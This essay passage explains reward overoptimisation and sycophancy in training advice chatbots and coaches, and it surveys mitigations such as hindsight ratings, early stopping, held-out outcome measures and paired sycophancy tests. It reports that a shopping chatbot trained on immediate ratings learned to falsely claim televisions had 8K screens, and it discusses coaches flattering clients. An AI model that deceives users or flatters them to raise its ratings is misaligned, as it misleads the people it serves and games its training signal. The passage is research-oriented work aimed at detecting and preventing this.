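Liang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. In the shopping simulation, the chatbot knew each product's features and the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored the result as follows:

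- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer required
- the lowest price of any suitable product ÷ the price paid, if the product was suitable

Training a chatbot on customers' immediate ratings raised their satisfaction but pushed a score of their purchases below zero. On this score, a customer who paid $500 for a suitable television when another suitable one cost $400 would get 0.8. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had 8K screens when they did not. Training it instead on ratings given with hindsight raised both satisfaction and the score.

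Two hundred people then each used one of two trained shopping chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before seeing the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
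| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots.

The experiment is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but it relied on facts that can be checked, such as whether a television has an 8K screen. Nobody can look up whether the employee will be happier in a year. A simulation of her year might be based on the assumption that people who quit bad jobs usually find better ones, and a coach trained on it would then learn to recommend quitting. The coach would have no incentive to deceive her, but it could still give her bad advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

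A developer could replace the simulation with real follow-up by asking clients again after three months and training the coach on their answers. This would be slow and would miss people who didn't reply. Good advice might also look bad because a client was unlucky, so the developer would need many answers for each kind of advice.

### Stopping early and keeping a measure in reserve

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise, most simply by penalising the coach for moving far from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not produce better replies at a given distance from the original model, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping early prevents some of the damage, but the developer has to know when to stop and cannot tell from the reward model's score,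 which is still rising as the replies get worse.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible warning sign in the model's probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how probable those answers were without the rubric. This probability peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The signal shows when a model has stopped learning to follow the rubric, but not whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

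Other methods try to make the reward harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes penalties for replies whose reward estimates are unreliable, which can be identified by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at random during training, so the model is not optimised for one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. These methods can catch accidental errors, but they are less useful against a preference that raters share. If five reward models are all trained on ratings from clients who enjoy praise, all five may give a flattering reply a similarly high score.

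Collecting fresh ratings during training has the same weakness. A developer can divide training into rounds and train a new reward model on the coach's latest replies in each. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplified assumptions, this adds β × d × log k to the gold score, their stand-in for true quality, where d is the total distance the model moves from its starting point, k is the number of rounds and β is a fitted constant. New ratings help the reward model keep up with the coach's new habits, but raters who liked flattery in the first round will probably still like it in later rounds.

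Sycophancy tests check whether a coach flatters its clients. A simple one presents the same dispute twice, once from the employee's side and once from her manager's, and the coach fails if it tells both that they are in the right. The pairing matters because a test that only rewarded disagreement would favour a coach that contradicted everyone. The test also needs clients who seem lonely, dependent or easily persuaded, to catch the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found. Even a coach that passes every version may not help its clients.

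The most direct protection is to keep an outcome measure out of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with human judgements not used in training, along with difficult prompts and safety tests. For a coach, the developer could reserve the written decision exercise or a three-month follow-up. If ratings rise while the reserved measure falls, the coach has been overoptimised.

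A developer who keeps a measure out of the reward can still overoptimise it by using it to choose between versions. Suppose the developer tests 20 equally good coaches with 200 clients each and releases the one with the best result. By luck alone, that coach will appear about 0.13 standard deviations better than it is. Testing it again with new clients can correct for this. The reserved measure may also be a poor proxy, and keeping it out of training does not make it valid.

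### Why satisfaction still matters

Developers should still consider what clients like, because a client who dislikes the coach may stop using it and miss its advice. Some of the managers in the 2024 trial barely used their chatbot. Suppose a blunt coach improves outcomes by 0.5 standard deviations among clients who stay, but only 30% stay. If those who leave gain nothing, the average improvement across all clients is 0.15 standard deviations. A more likeable coach that improves outcomes by 0.3 but keeps 80% of its clients would average 0.24.

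OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Clients are well placed to report that a coach misunderstood them, repeated itself or asked ten questions in a row, and an expert reading the transcript may miss how tiresome that was. Honest advice also need not be unpopular, since training with hindsight in the RLHS experiment lowered the chatbot's immediate satisfaction score by only 0.05 points.

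Agreement can also be the right response, for instance if the manager is harassing the employee and she can afford to leave. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable advice makes people more certain that they are right, but this is harmful only when they are wrong or the coach has no good grounds for agreeing. A coach trained never to endorse a plan would fail this employee, just as a flattering coach would fail a woman with two months' savings. Both women might give the same reply a thumbs up, so the rating cannot distinguish good support from flattery.

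A developer can set a minimum for satisfaction instead of maximising it. For example, he might require an average rating of at least 3.5 out of 5 and choose the coach that does best on the reserved outcome among those that meet it. Raising a rating further through flattery would not help a coach get chosen. The minimum would be somewhat arbitrary. An average could also hide a group of clients who dislike the coach and leave, so he would need to check who stops using it and why.
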